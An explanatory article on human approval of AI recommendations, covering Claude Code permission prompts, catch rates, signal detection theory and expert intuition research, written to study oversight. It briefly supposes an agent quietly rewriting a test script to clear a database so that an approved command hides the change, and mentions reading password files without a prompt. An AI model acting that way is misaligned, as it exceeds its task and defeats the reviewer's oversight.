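# Human approval of AI recommendations under time pressure and familiarity

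## What does approving an AI's proposal involve, and how is it measured?

Many AI systems propose an answer or an action, called a recommendation, that takes effect only if a person, called the reviewer, accepts it. Hospitals use such systems to read scans and tissue slides. Programmers use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files, and stop at some steps to ask for permission. Lawmakers also rely on this arrangement, as in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Much of the relevant research is older than current AI and concerns people who supervised automation in aircraft, power stations and factories.

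A permission prompt is a request for approval of one specific action. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, displays a box before it runs a project's tests. The box contains the description "Run the test suite", the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" Anthropic's documentation shows four possible answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions in the user's place; and no.

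Before a laboratory sequences a tumour's DNA directly, a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells, because the method needs at least 25%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make this estimate online for 20 tissue images. The experts first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with a prediction from a working image-analysis model on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. If it estimates 40% when the true figure is 20%, an expert who accepts the estimate clears the sample for a test that may give a false negative.

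The programmer must approve or reject the agent's command, usually without having written one of their own to compare it with. The pathologist already has a professional estimate and can choose any value between it and the model's. Which measurements make sense in each case depends on this difference.

### From noticing to answering

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. In the short version of this loop that applies to a single recommendation, the reviewer notices the request, works out what it means, judges whether it is sound, and accepts or rejects it.

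Most of what can go wrong in an approval happens before the reviewer answers. Gaube and colleagues ask of any monitoring task whether the relevant information is available, whether the person detects it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Suppose an agent asks to run `npm test`, which runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test", and the agent rewrote that script ten minutes ago so that it also clears a database. The prompt looks the same as before and doesn't mention the change. The earlier edit may have appeared in the session's log, but the reviewer scrolled past it. Or the reviewer may have read the edit but mistaken the database for a disposable copy. The reviewer approves the command in all three cases. A fuller prompt would help with the missing information but do little for a reviewer who misunderstands the database.

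An agent's proposed step is harder to understand and judge than a single diagnosis. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan over many steps, what it has already done and what this step might set off, while judging the step as an expert in the task would. The paper argues that current interfaces do not help approvers do this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who is asked to approve a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command.

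The responses open to a reviewer vary between systems. Developers using Anthropic's agent toolkit can let a reviewer alter an action before it runs, reject it with a reason or suggest another route. In Claude Code, answering "yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command normally saves a rule for later sessions in the same code repository, so one answer can approve many future requests. Rejecting a proposal also takes more than judging it correctly. Gaube and colleagues include authority, skill and willingness among the preconditions for intervening, along with the time and effort it takes. A junior doctor, for example, may suspect that the software is wrong but lack the authority to overrule it.

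### Reliance errors and automation bias

Reviewers show overreliance when they accept a wrong recommendation and under-reliance when they reject a correct one. Both terms describe an outcome without explaining it. For example, a careful reviewer will sometimes accept a bad recommendation because the evidence against it was not available.

Automation bias is one possible explanation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term, which grew out of aviation research, for the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking information and judging for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong cue, and errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the system failed to flag. For example, some software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who reports a nonexistent bleed because the software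 marked it makes an error of commission. Missing a real bleed because the software didn't mark it is an error of omission.

Approval records show few omissions, because reviewers can't reject an action they were never asked to approve. For example, Claude Code doesn't ask for approval before running a built-in set of commands that it classes as read-only. One of them prints a file's contents, so a reviewer who relies on prompts to flag anything risky may never learn that the agent opened a file of passwords.

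Rosbach and colleagues measured errors of commission by counting negative consultations, an established measure in medicine. They counted cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, the model's prediction was on the wrong side, and the expert's second estimate was also on the wrong side. These cases made up about 7% of all estimates the experts gave with the model's help, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies from other medical fields.

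The 7% is calculated over a total that includes cases in which the model was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong, so the model could not have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The share must be higher among cases where a wrong prediction followed a correct first estimate. However, the count itself may be too high, because the experts never repeated the task unaided. Visual estimates of tumour cells vary widely, so some of the changes from a correct to a wrong estimate may reflect ordinary variation that happened to match the model's prediction. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the model than without it.

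### What an approval rate leaves out

The approval rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, is the easiest figure to collect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code. Two reviewers can both have this rate but catch different numbers of harmful requests. Suppose each reviews the same 1,000 requests from an agent, 20 of which are harmful. Reviewer A rejects 15 harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, while Reviewer B rejects 3 harmful requests and 27 harmless ones. Both approve 970 requests, or 97%.

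Telling them apart requires two other figures. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. The table also includes, for comparison, a person who approves everything without reading it.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected (of 20) | 15 | 3 | 0 |
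| Harmless requests rejected (of 980) | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 15% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 1.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.0% |

Reviewer A makes the right decision 980 times out of 1,000. So does the person who approves everything without reading, because 980 of the requests were harmless. Reviewer B stopped three harmful actions but scores lower than both. The percentage of correct decisions treats a needless refusal and an approved harmful action as equally bad. If one approved harmful action is instead counted as being as bad as 100 needless refusals, A's mistakes are equivalent to 515 needless refusals, B's to 1,727 and the non-reader's to 2,000.

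A lower approval rate would not prove that a reviewer was careful either. Someone who rejected 300 of the 1,000 requests at random would stop about 6 of the harmful ones, twice as many as B, and about 294 harmless ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise argues that a high correction rate does not by itself amount to good oversight, and that auditors should read individual cases alongside the rates.

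The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody knows which 20 requests are the harmful ones, so researchers plant them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends inserting materially incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking the actions before they have any consequence. It would combine the results with how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. The paper asks for this much evidence because, if the approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its official configuration suggests.

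*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports counts of this kind from an experiment. With ordinary human approval, participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions shown to them in permission prompts, a catch rate of just under 60%. Participants who had written their own permission rules beforehand approved 133 of 199, a catch rate of about 33%. The second group saw only the actions that their rules had passed on for a decision, so their lower catch rate could reflect less careful reviewing, a different mix of requests, or both.

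It also tends to be based on small samples. Reviewer A's 75% comes from 20 harmful requests, and catching 15 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a long-run catch rate between about 51% and 91%.

### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

A reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so the catch rate has to be read together with the false rejection rate. Signal detection theory gives a principled way to do this. Psychologists developed it for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone has sounded or a face is familiar. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, from TU Dresden, used it in two online experiments on people checking information that an AI had extracted.

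The theory assumes that every request gives the reviewer some impression of risk. Harmful requests give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions are noisy and the two groups overlap, so a harmless command can look riskier than a harmful one. The reviewer sets a criterion somewhere along this scale and rejects whatever lies above it. The results depend on two separate factors, which are how far apart the two groups are in perceived risk and where the reviewer sets the criterion.

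The distance between the groups is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.84 gives roughly 1. For Reviewer A, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.0153) is −2.16, so d′ is about 2.8. For Reviewer B, z(0.15) is −1.04 and z(0.0276) is −1.92, so d′ is about 0.9. A person who rejects requests at random has a d′ of 0.

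The position of the criterion has a measure as well:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

When c is calculated with rejection as the target response, a positive value means a general tendency to accept. A's c is about 0.7 and B's is about 1.5. Both tend to accept, which is reasonable when 98% of the requests are harmless, and B's tendency is stronger.

Separating sensitivity from criterion shows what would happen if A and B tried to be stricter. With the same sensitivity, A could raise the catch rate from 75% to 90% by rejecting about 59 harmless requests instead of 15. B would have to reject around 410 of the 980 harmless requests to reach even 75%, and the approval rate would drop to about 58%, which no team would accept for long. Telling reviewers to be more careful shifts their criterion. B's main problem is that harmful and harmless requests look too much alike, and the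 instruction doesn't fix that unless it also leads B to look at more evidence.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that the percentage of correct answers can mislead even when the two kinds of item are equally common. In his memory test, people see 25 old faces and 25 new ones. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, scoring 84% correct. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly accepts half of the new ones, scoring 74%. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0, so their scores differ because of how readily they answer "old", not because one has a better memory. Wixted also warns against testing people with only one kind of item, which he describes as a surprisingly common mistake. An experiment that plants harmful requests but records nothing about the harmless ones yields a catch rate, which is not enough to calculate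 sensitivity.

The simple version of the theory assumes that impressions of risk follow two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of real requests. For example, a reviewer might catch every file deletion but miss every data leak, and the overall d′ would be an average that describes neither type of harm. When there are enough cases, it is safer to compute the rates for each type separately.

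### Whether the pair beats the AI alone

A good d′ does not yet show that the reviewer improves the outcome. That depends on how often the AI is right without help. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for tasks with two possible answers, such as malignant or benign. Let pH be the share of cases the person gets right alone and pAI the share the AI gets right alone. HR is the share of correct AI advice that the person takes when the two disagree, and FAR is the share of incorrect AI advice that the person takes when they disagree. Then

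accuracy of the pair = pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, and assumes that people do not change their minds when the AI agrees with them. The second covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person keeps their answer. The third covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person switches to the AI's answer. If both are wrong, they agree on the wrong answer and the procedure cannot correct it. The formula also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

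If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with HR at 0.6 and FAR at 0.4, the terms are 0.56, 0.084 and 0.144, which sum to 0.788. The pair does better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. Compared with accepting all of the AI's advice, the reviewer gains 8.4 correct decisions per 100 cases by rejecting wrong advice and loses 9.6 by rejecting correct advice.

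The reviewer could raise the pair's accuracy in two ways. One is to get better at telling good advice from bad. If FAR stayed at 0.4, the pair would match the AI once HR reached 0.65. The other is to accept more advice. A reviewer with the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.5) who accepted 80% of the correct advice would also accept about 63% of the wrong advice, and the pair would reach 0.804. When the AI is the better judge, deferring more can raise average accuracy even though it lets more of the AI's errors through. Whether the higher average is worth the extra errors depends on which errors they are, and the formula weights all errors equally.

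Berger and colleagues estimated these quantities from ten datasets, drawn from studies published between 2019 and 2024, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some studies involved dermatologists or endoscopists and others involved members of the public. The AI aids ranged from a simple word-based classifier to ChatGPT 3.5. On average, people took the AI's advice in only 34% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and resisted it in 80% of cases where it was wrong and they had been right. Correct opposing advice arose in 21% of all cases and incorrect opposing advice in 13%, so on these averages resisting the advice kept about 10 decisions in 100 correct and left about 14 wrong.

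Under-reliance caused the bigger loss in these data, which is not what the literature on automation bias would lead one to expect. Part of the explanation is that the rates cover only disagreements, where the person has an answer of their own to defend. A programmer who looks at a permission prompt often has no prior answer, so it would be rash to assume that programmers would also reject 80% of harmful commands. For three of the source studies, the researchers also had to infer the disagreements from a control group, because nobody had recorded the participants' first answers.

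For the same reason, the catch rate differs from 1 − FAR. In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100. The person disagrees in 14 of them and resists 60% of the time, which stops 8.4 errors. In the other 6, the person had the same wrong answer and accepts at once. The catch rate over all 20 wrong recommendations is therefore 42%.

### When the recommendation is a number

A pathologist's percentage does not have to match the model's or ignore it. For estimates of this kind researchers use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

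weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. An expert who first says 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, the typical weight is about 0.3. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI aid in a 2022 study averaged about 0.54. As a rule of thumb, a weight of 0.5 is sensible when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but someone with good reason to think the adviser more accurate should go higher.

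The measure doesn't show whether moving was the right decision. If the sample in the example really contained 22% tumour cells, the expert started on the correct side of the 25% threshold and ended on the wrong side after moving only half the distance. If the sample had contained 35%, the same move would have corrected a mistake.

The measure also has technical limits. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the case is dropped. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative value, so an expert who goes from 20% to 10% after seeing 40% scores −0.5. Researchers often clip such values to 0, which hides the move away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1, the size of the person's move divided by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. It gives the same expert 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25,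 the score of someone who moved a quarter of the way toward the advice.

They therefore also fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The AI's prediction carried nearly as much weight as the expert's first estimate. This calculation isn't possible for most permission prompts, because the reviewer records no first estimate and answers only yes or no.

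## How do experienced people decide quickly in familiar situations?

A reviewer who records no first estimate may still have formed one, because experienced people often know what they would do within seconds of seeing a familiar situation. An influential account of how they do this comes from interviews that the psychologist Gary Klein and his co-workers conducted in 1985 with fireground commanders, the officers who decide where crews and equipment go at a fire. The US Army paid for the study because it wanted better decision aids for its command staff.

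In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found that fire commanders recognised the kind of situation they faced and took the action that usually goes with it, hardly ever choosing between options. The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision.

### What the commanders described

The 26 officers had an average of 23 years of firefighting experience, and all had at least 12. Each described a challenging incident without interruption, starting from the alarm. The interviewer then went back over the account, built a timeline and asked about every decision point, a moment when the commander could have acted differently. There were 156 decision points across the 32 incidents.

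The researchers had expected time pressure to limit commanders to comparing two options. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but commanders usually considered only one option.

| How the commander arrived at the action | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and its usual action | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 (11.5%) |
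| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |
| Decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Commanders made 78% of these decisions in under a minute, by their own estimate. Even when they compared options, they usually based their choice on one consideration, such as safety or speed.

The pumping-station fire is in a separate column because the crews, who came from six small towns, had never fought anything like it. An oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter. The crews argued over what to do, spent the third day only planning, and took a week to contain the fire with the help of outside consultants. Commanders compared options at 36% of decision points in that fire, compared with about 7% elsewhere.

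### From cue to action

A commander arriving at a fire notices cues such as the colour of the smoke, the building's materials and how fast the flames are moving. The commander combines these cues with knowledge of how fires behave and the current goal, such as rescuing people or saving the building next door, and recognises the fire as a familiar type. Klein and colleagues called such a type a prototype. The commanders they studied almost never compared a fire with one particular earlier fire, so the researchers thought a prototype formed as hundreds of similar fires merged in memory.

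When a commander recognizes a situation, a typical action comes to mind, followed by one or two standard alternatives. If the situation closely fits the familiar pattern, the commander acts at once. If something about it is unusual, the commander first imagines carrying the action out. One rescue officer spent a few seconds picturing how he would lift an unconscious driver out through the severed roof of a car, ran through it at least once more, and then gave the order. If the imagined action fails, the commander modifies it or tries imagining the next one, and stops at the first that seems workable.

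Recognition also creates expectations. When water reaches the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At one plastics factory fire, it didn't, and the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. When an expectation fails like this, the commander reconsiders what kind of situation it is.

The best example in the report is a captain who led a crew into a smoky house and directed water at the flames he could see. The water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. He attributed the decision to a sixth sense, but the researchers inferred that he had reacted to a pattern that didn't fit. He could feel the heat partly because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open.

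### A rescue on an overpass

In an incident described in the appendix, a lieutenant considered several options in under a minute. A woman had fallen from a highway overpass and was lying semi-conscious, face down, across the metal bars that held up a road sign. Two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her. He needed to secure her before she slipped.

The usual equipment was a harness that fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and the two men. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He next considered the standard alternative, a rescue strap, but it had the same drawback. He couldn't think of another way to use the strap that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. It could go on from behind and had a single buckle, so he ordered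 his crew to use it.

The belt turned out to be too big because it was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. When the woman began to slide off the bars, she slipped through it. She survived because the lieutenant had earlier sent a ladder truck to the road below, and its crew caught her. Tying a rope around her wrists would have worked better, but he thought of that only afterwards.

He never compared options, which let him reach an answer within a minute but also led him to use a belt that didn't fit. People who test an action by imagining it check only the features they think to imagine.

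### Limits of the interviews

Klein and colleagues studied how the commanders made decisions and noted errors of judgement in several incidents, but did not score whether the decisions were right. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of how experienced people decide than of how well they decide.

The accounts also depend on memory. Thirteen of the 32 incidents were more than a year old, and the floor collapse had happened ten years before the interview. The report's two versions of that story differ slightly. In the main text, the crew is out before the floor collapses, but in the appendix, the captain is still inside and escapes through a window. An option that someone considered for two seconds and dropped could easily be missing from an account like this.

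The researchers partly constructed some of the decision points. The officers rarely felt they had chosen anything, so the interviewers asked what else they could have done, or what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested the alternative themselves. If some of those alternatives were never realistic, the count of decisions made by recognition is too high. The team also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way.

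Choosing non-routine incidents probably pushed the result in the other direction, because hard cases should produce more deliberation than ordinary ones. The interviewers also asked first about rules and comparisons, and the officers insisted they hadn't made any. The researchers presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of the model. According to Klein's later paper with Daniel Kahneman, other studies then found the same pattern in fields including military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

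### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, in a research tradition known as heuristics and biases. He and Klein expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust an expert's intuition.

The first is an environment with stable regularities, where noticeable cues are reliably connected to what happens next. For example, buildings usually give signs before they collapse. People can't use public signs to predict share prices, because traders would already have acted on them. A regular environment can still involve a good deal of chance, as in poker, where skilled players lose many hands.

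The second condition is that people have been able to learn the cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about specific cases, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

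People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Kahneman's doubts about intuition went back to his time in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each one and could tell how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

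Experiments on professionals strengthened the doubts about expert judgement. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of the judgements of each of 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality tests. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, probably because people judge the same case differently on different days. A later review covered 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein thought this result applied to noisy environments with weak cues. They expected people to learn cues that are simple and valid.

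Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition comes from years of practice or from a mental shortcut. Both kinds arrive quickly, without visible reasons, and feel the same. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can make someone very sure. People also skip checks that would take seconds. In one problem, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked for the ball's price, about half the students at top American universities answered 10 cents instead of the correct 5 cents, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

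Klein is still partly right, because experts can be good at noticing that a situation is abnormal, as the captain was in the hot, quiet room. But noticing that events don't fit the expected pattern is a different skill from knowing whether one's own hunch is sound.

### Approving an option that someone else produced

In Klein's recognition model, a commander thinks of a single option and then imagines what would happen if he used it. The reviewer of an AI system is handed the option, so approving it can resemble the second step alone. The lieutenant on the overpass could think of the belt only because he already knew how the woman was lying and where his men were standing, whereas a programmer can receive a request to run `npm test` without having looked at anything.

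*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a division of labour in which the AI gathers the information, works out possible solutions and sometimes makes the decision too. In a doctoral thesis examined in Munich in January 2025, Zhang concluded that people therefore often cannot work effectively with a recommendation they had no part in generating, particularly when it is wrong. The recognition model suggests a reason, though this inference goes beyond the firefighter data. A person who hasn't assessed the situation has few expectations that a bad recommendation could contradict.

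An expert whose first idea is usually workable can reasonably consider only that idea. When the idea comes from an AI, whether it is reasonable to consider only that idea depends on how well the AI performs on that kind of case.

The fireground study can't settle the matter because it contains almost no approvals. The researchers had a category for commanders who chose from options someone else supplied, but they put none of the 156 decision points in it. A few incidents come close. One commander, relieved by a senior officer, received an order he thought was wrong and had to deliberate about whether to obey it. Another accepted his crews' judgement that a burning apartment was too dangerous and didn't go to look, because he was confident they would have stayed if they could. At the plastics factory, a captain radioed a chief he had seldom worked with that the fire was far worse than it looked,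 then climbed down from the roof to repeat it in person because he doubted the chief had believed him. In the last two cases, the response depended heavily on how well people knew whoever was reporting.

Being given an answer may also change what the reviewer notices. Kahneman and Klein attribute anchoring, the influence of the first figure seen on later estimates, to what that figure brings to mind. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, while people who start from $30,000 are more likely to think of Volkswagens. Kahneman and Klein estimate that the two groups' answers would differ by about $35,000. A pathologist who sees a prediction of 40% might similarly focus on the densest clusters of tumour cells.

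### Aids for the assessment or for the answer

In 1988 Klein and colleagues hypothesized that, under time pressure, people would ignore decision aids that supplied options or perform worse with them, while aids that helped people understand the situation would improve their decisions. They had not tested this hypothesis.

Hospital research gives some support to the idea that experts ignore such aids. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) cite the recognition model to suggest why recommendations can fail to influence experts, especially when they arrive after the expert has decided. They studied treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers have built many systems that recommend sepsis treatments, but they report that none had entered clinical practice. They interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to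 think aloud over difficult cases while using prototype displays. The displays showed recommended plans and other information, such as unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. Different kinds of information affected the physicians' reasoning differently, for example by prompting them to consider an alternative or resolve a contradiction. The study is good evidence about how doctors think with such aids, but it doesn't show that patients would do better.

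*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes aviation systems that deliver a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the pilot's decision. Its alternative helps pilots answer earlier questions, such as which airports are nearby and what condition they are in.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) provides a more direct test. Some participants saw information about the task's context and others saw explanations of the algorithm. The two groups agreed equally on final decisions, but those who saw the context were less inclined to over-rely on the system and better at identifying the conditions in which it erred. This fits Klein's prediction. Both groups also became more confident in their decisions, but confidence is weak evidence of improvement.

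The same caution applies when a recommendation matches what the reviewer already thought. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that this agreement raises people's confidence, perhaps wrongly. If an agent and a programmer have read the same misleading log, their agreement adds very little evidence that the recommendation is right.

### Whether reviewers can learn from their approvals

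Kahneman and Klein did not write about approving AI recommendations, so applying their two conditions to it is an inference. Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of error. A command that deletes a directory looks dangerous in the prompt, and a programmer can learn to spot it. The rewritten test script from the earlier example leaves no sign in the prompt, so practice at reading prompts would not help. A new version of the model may also make different mistakes, so some of what the reviewer has learned would be out of date.

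Poor feedback is the bigger difficulty. When a reviewer rejects a command, the agent doesn't run it, so the reviewer usually never finds out whether it was harmless. When the reviewer approves a command and nothing seems to happen, it may still have copied a password somewhere. If someone approves all 1,000 requests in the earlier example, and a quarter of the 20 harmful actions cause damage that anybody notices, that person learns of 5 mistakes and can't tell the other 15 from the 980 good decisions.

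Pilots and planners faced a related problem with older software. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) used the word "brittleness" for the way such tools can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person in the loop as the usual safeguard. But an unanticipated situation may well be new to that person too, as the oil fire was to the chiefs from the six towns. The person then has to work the problem out slowly, and an approval request allows for that only if someone realises the case is unusual.

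Some approvals do give good feedback. When a change breaks a program's tests, the programmer finds out within minutes, and after seeing hundreds of these failures should get better at predicting them. That skill may not extend to security. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Similarly, an experienced programmer who is quick and accurate about commands that break the build might be just as quick, but not accurate, about commands that leak data.

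## How does familiarity with the case, the field or the system affect acceptance?

A reviewer can be familiar with the case, the field or the system, and each affects approvals differently. A programmer who has run hundreds of tests knows what a test command normally looks like, so an answer comes to mind quickly when the AI asks to run one. Knowledge of the field gives a reviewer grounds for overruling the AI, but sometimes also more confidence than the knowledge justifies, so a senior doctor who is new to a piece of software may reject its sound advice. A reviewer who has worked with one system for months can rely on its track record, and even a beginner who has used the same coding agent all year may hardly question it.

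### Having an answer already

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to think aloud while deciding whether to follow an AI's predictions. Half the participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The AI was a conventional statistical model. Participants answered 16 cases alone, then saw them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on only 10 of the 16.

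Participants used three kinds of intuition. Some had a feeling about the answer. One, reading a truck driver's profile, thought that hauling private goods pays well and decided to ignore the AI. Participants also had views about how much particular details should count, such as age mattering more than education, and doubted a prediction if its explanation weighted those details differently. Others commented on the AI's weaknesses, such as trouble with unusual biographies or mistakes it had made about similar people. Any of these could lead someone to overrule the AI. Chen and colleagues caution that one can't tell from the comments which kind had the most influence, or whether overruling the AI was right.

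People with a strong intuition tended to disregard the AI's prediction when it contradicted them and accepted it quickly when it agreed, sometimes without checking the explanation. People with a weak intuition studied the explanation and usually deferred to the AI if they found nothing wrong with it. A reviewer may therefore look least closely when the AI confirms a strong first impression, including when both the reviewer and the AI are wrong.

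The table adds up the study's counts across both tasks and both kinds of explanation.

| First answer, alone | AI's prediction | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 177 of 183 (97%) |
| Wrong | Right | 51 of 77 (66%) |
| Right | Wrong | 37 of 69 (54%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 13 of 87 (15%) |

Having the right answer beforehand helped, but people still gave it up in 32 of the 69 cases where the AI was wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people resisted such advice 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues' participants may have resisted less because they often didn't recognise the repeated cases or couldn't recall their first answers, so they had no earlier answer in mind to keep. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation, as with the pathologists' estimates.

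### Whether people use the advice at all

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, divided the use of advice into two stages. In the activation stage, people decide whether to use the advice at all. In the integration stage, those who use it decide how far to shift their judgement towards it.

In the study's four main experiments, 436 online participants in the US tried to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a forum post or a person's income level. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice, and could then move the slider. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and told the rest that it came from other people. Both groups got the same advice, which was the average of about 50 earlier participants' answers.

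For paintings, cities and incomes, participants generally thought an AI would do better than an average person, and they used advice more often when it was labeled as AI advice. For paintings, the rates were 52% with the AI label and 46% with the human label. For sarcasm, participants had more confidence in people, and the rates were 34% with the AI label and 40% with the human label. Among those who changed their answers, the label made no detectable difference to the size of the change. Belief in the adviser predicted whether participants used the advice, but not how much they used it.

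A permission prompt has no equivalent of the integration stage, because a programmer can't accept half a command. Nobody tested such prompts in these experiments, but if the model applies to them, a programmer's belief about the agent could influence the whole decision before they have read the command.

However, participants' belief in the adviser had a modest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in that belief raised the odds of using the advice by about 28%, while the same increase in confidence in their own first answer lowered the odds by about 44%. People's view of the case therefore mattered more than their view of the adviser. The effect of belief also disappeared when the researchers told participants that the advice on paintings was 65% accurate, and it reversed when they said 95%.

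### Knowledge of the field

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who had practised for an average of 8.6 years. The dermatologists decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They received advice from a working image model, which the researchers again labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. On their own, the dermatologists were right about 68% of the time, while the model was right 83% of the time. They used its advice in only about 30% of cases, and their accuracy after seeing it was 74%. More experienced dermatologists used the advice less often, but experience had no detectable effect on how much they changed their answers when they did use it.

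That would be reasonable if the most experienced dermatologists were more accurate than the model. Other research suggests that experts also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that experienced radiologists ignored correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and that professional forecasters lost accuracy by giving algorithms less weight than laypeople did. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells were also reluctant to take advice that contradicted them.

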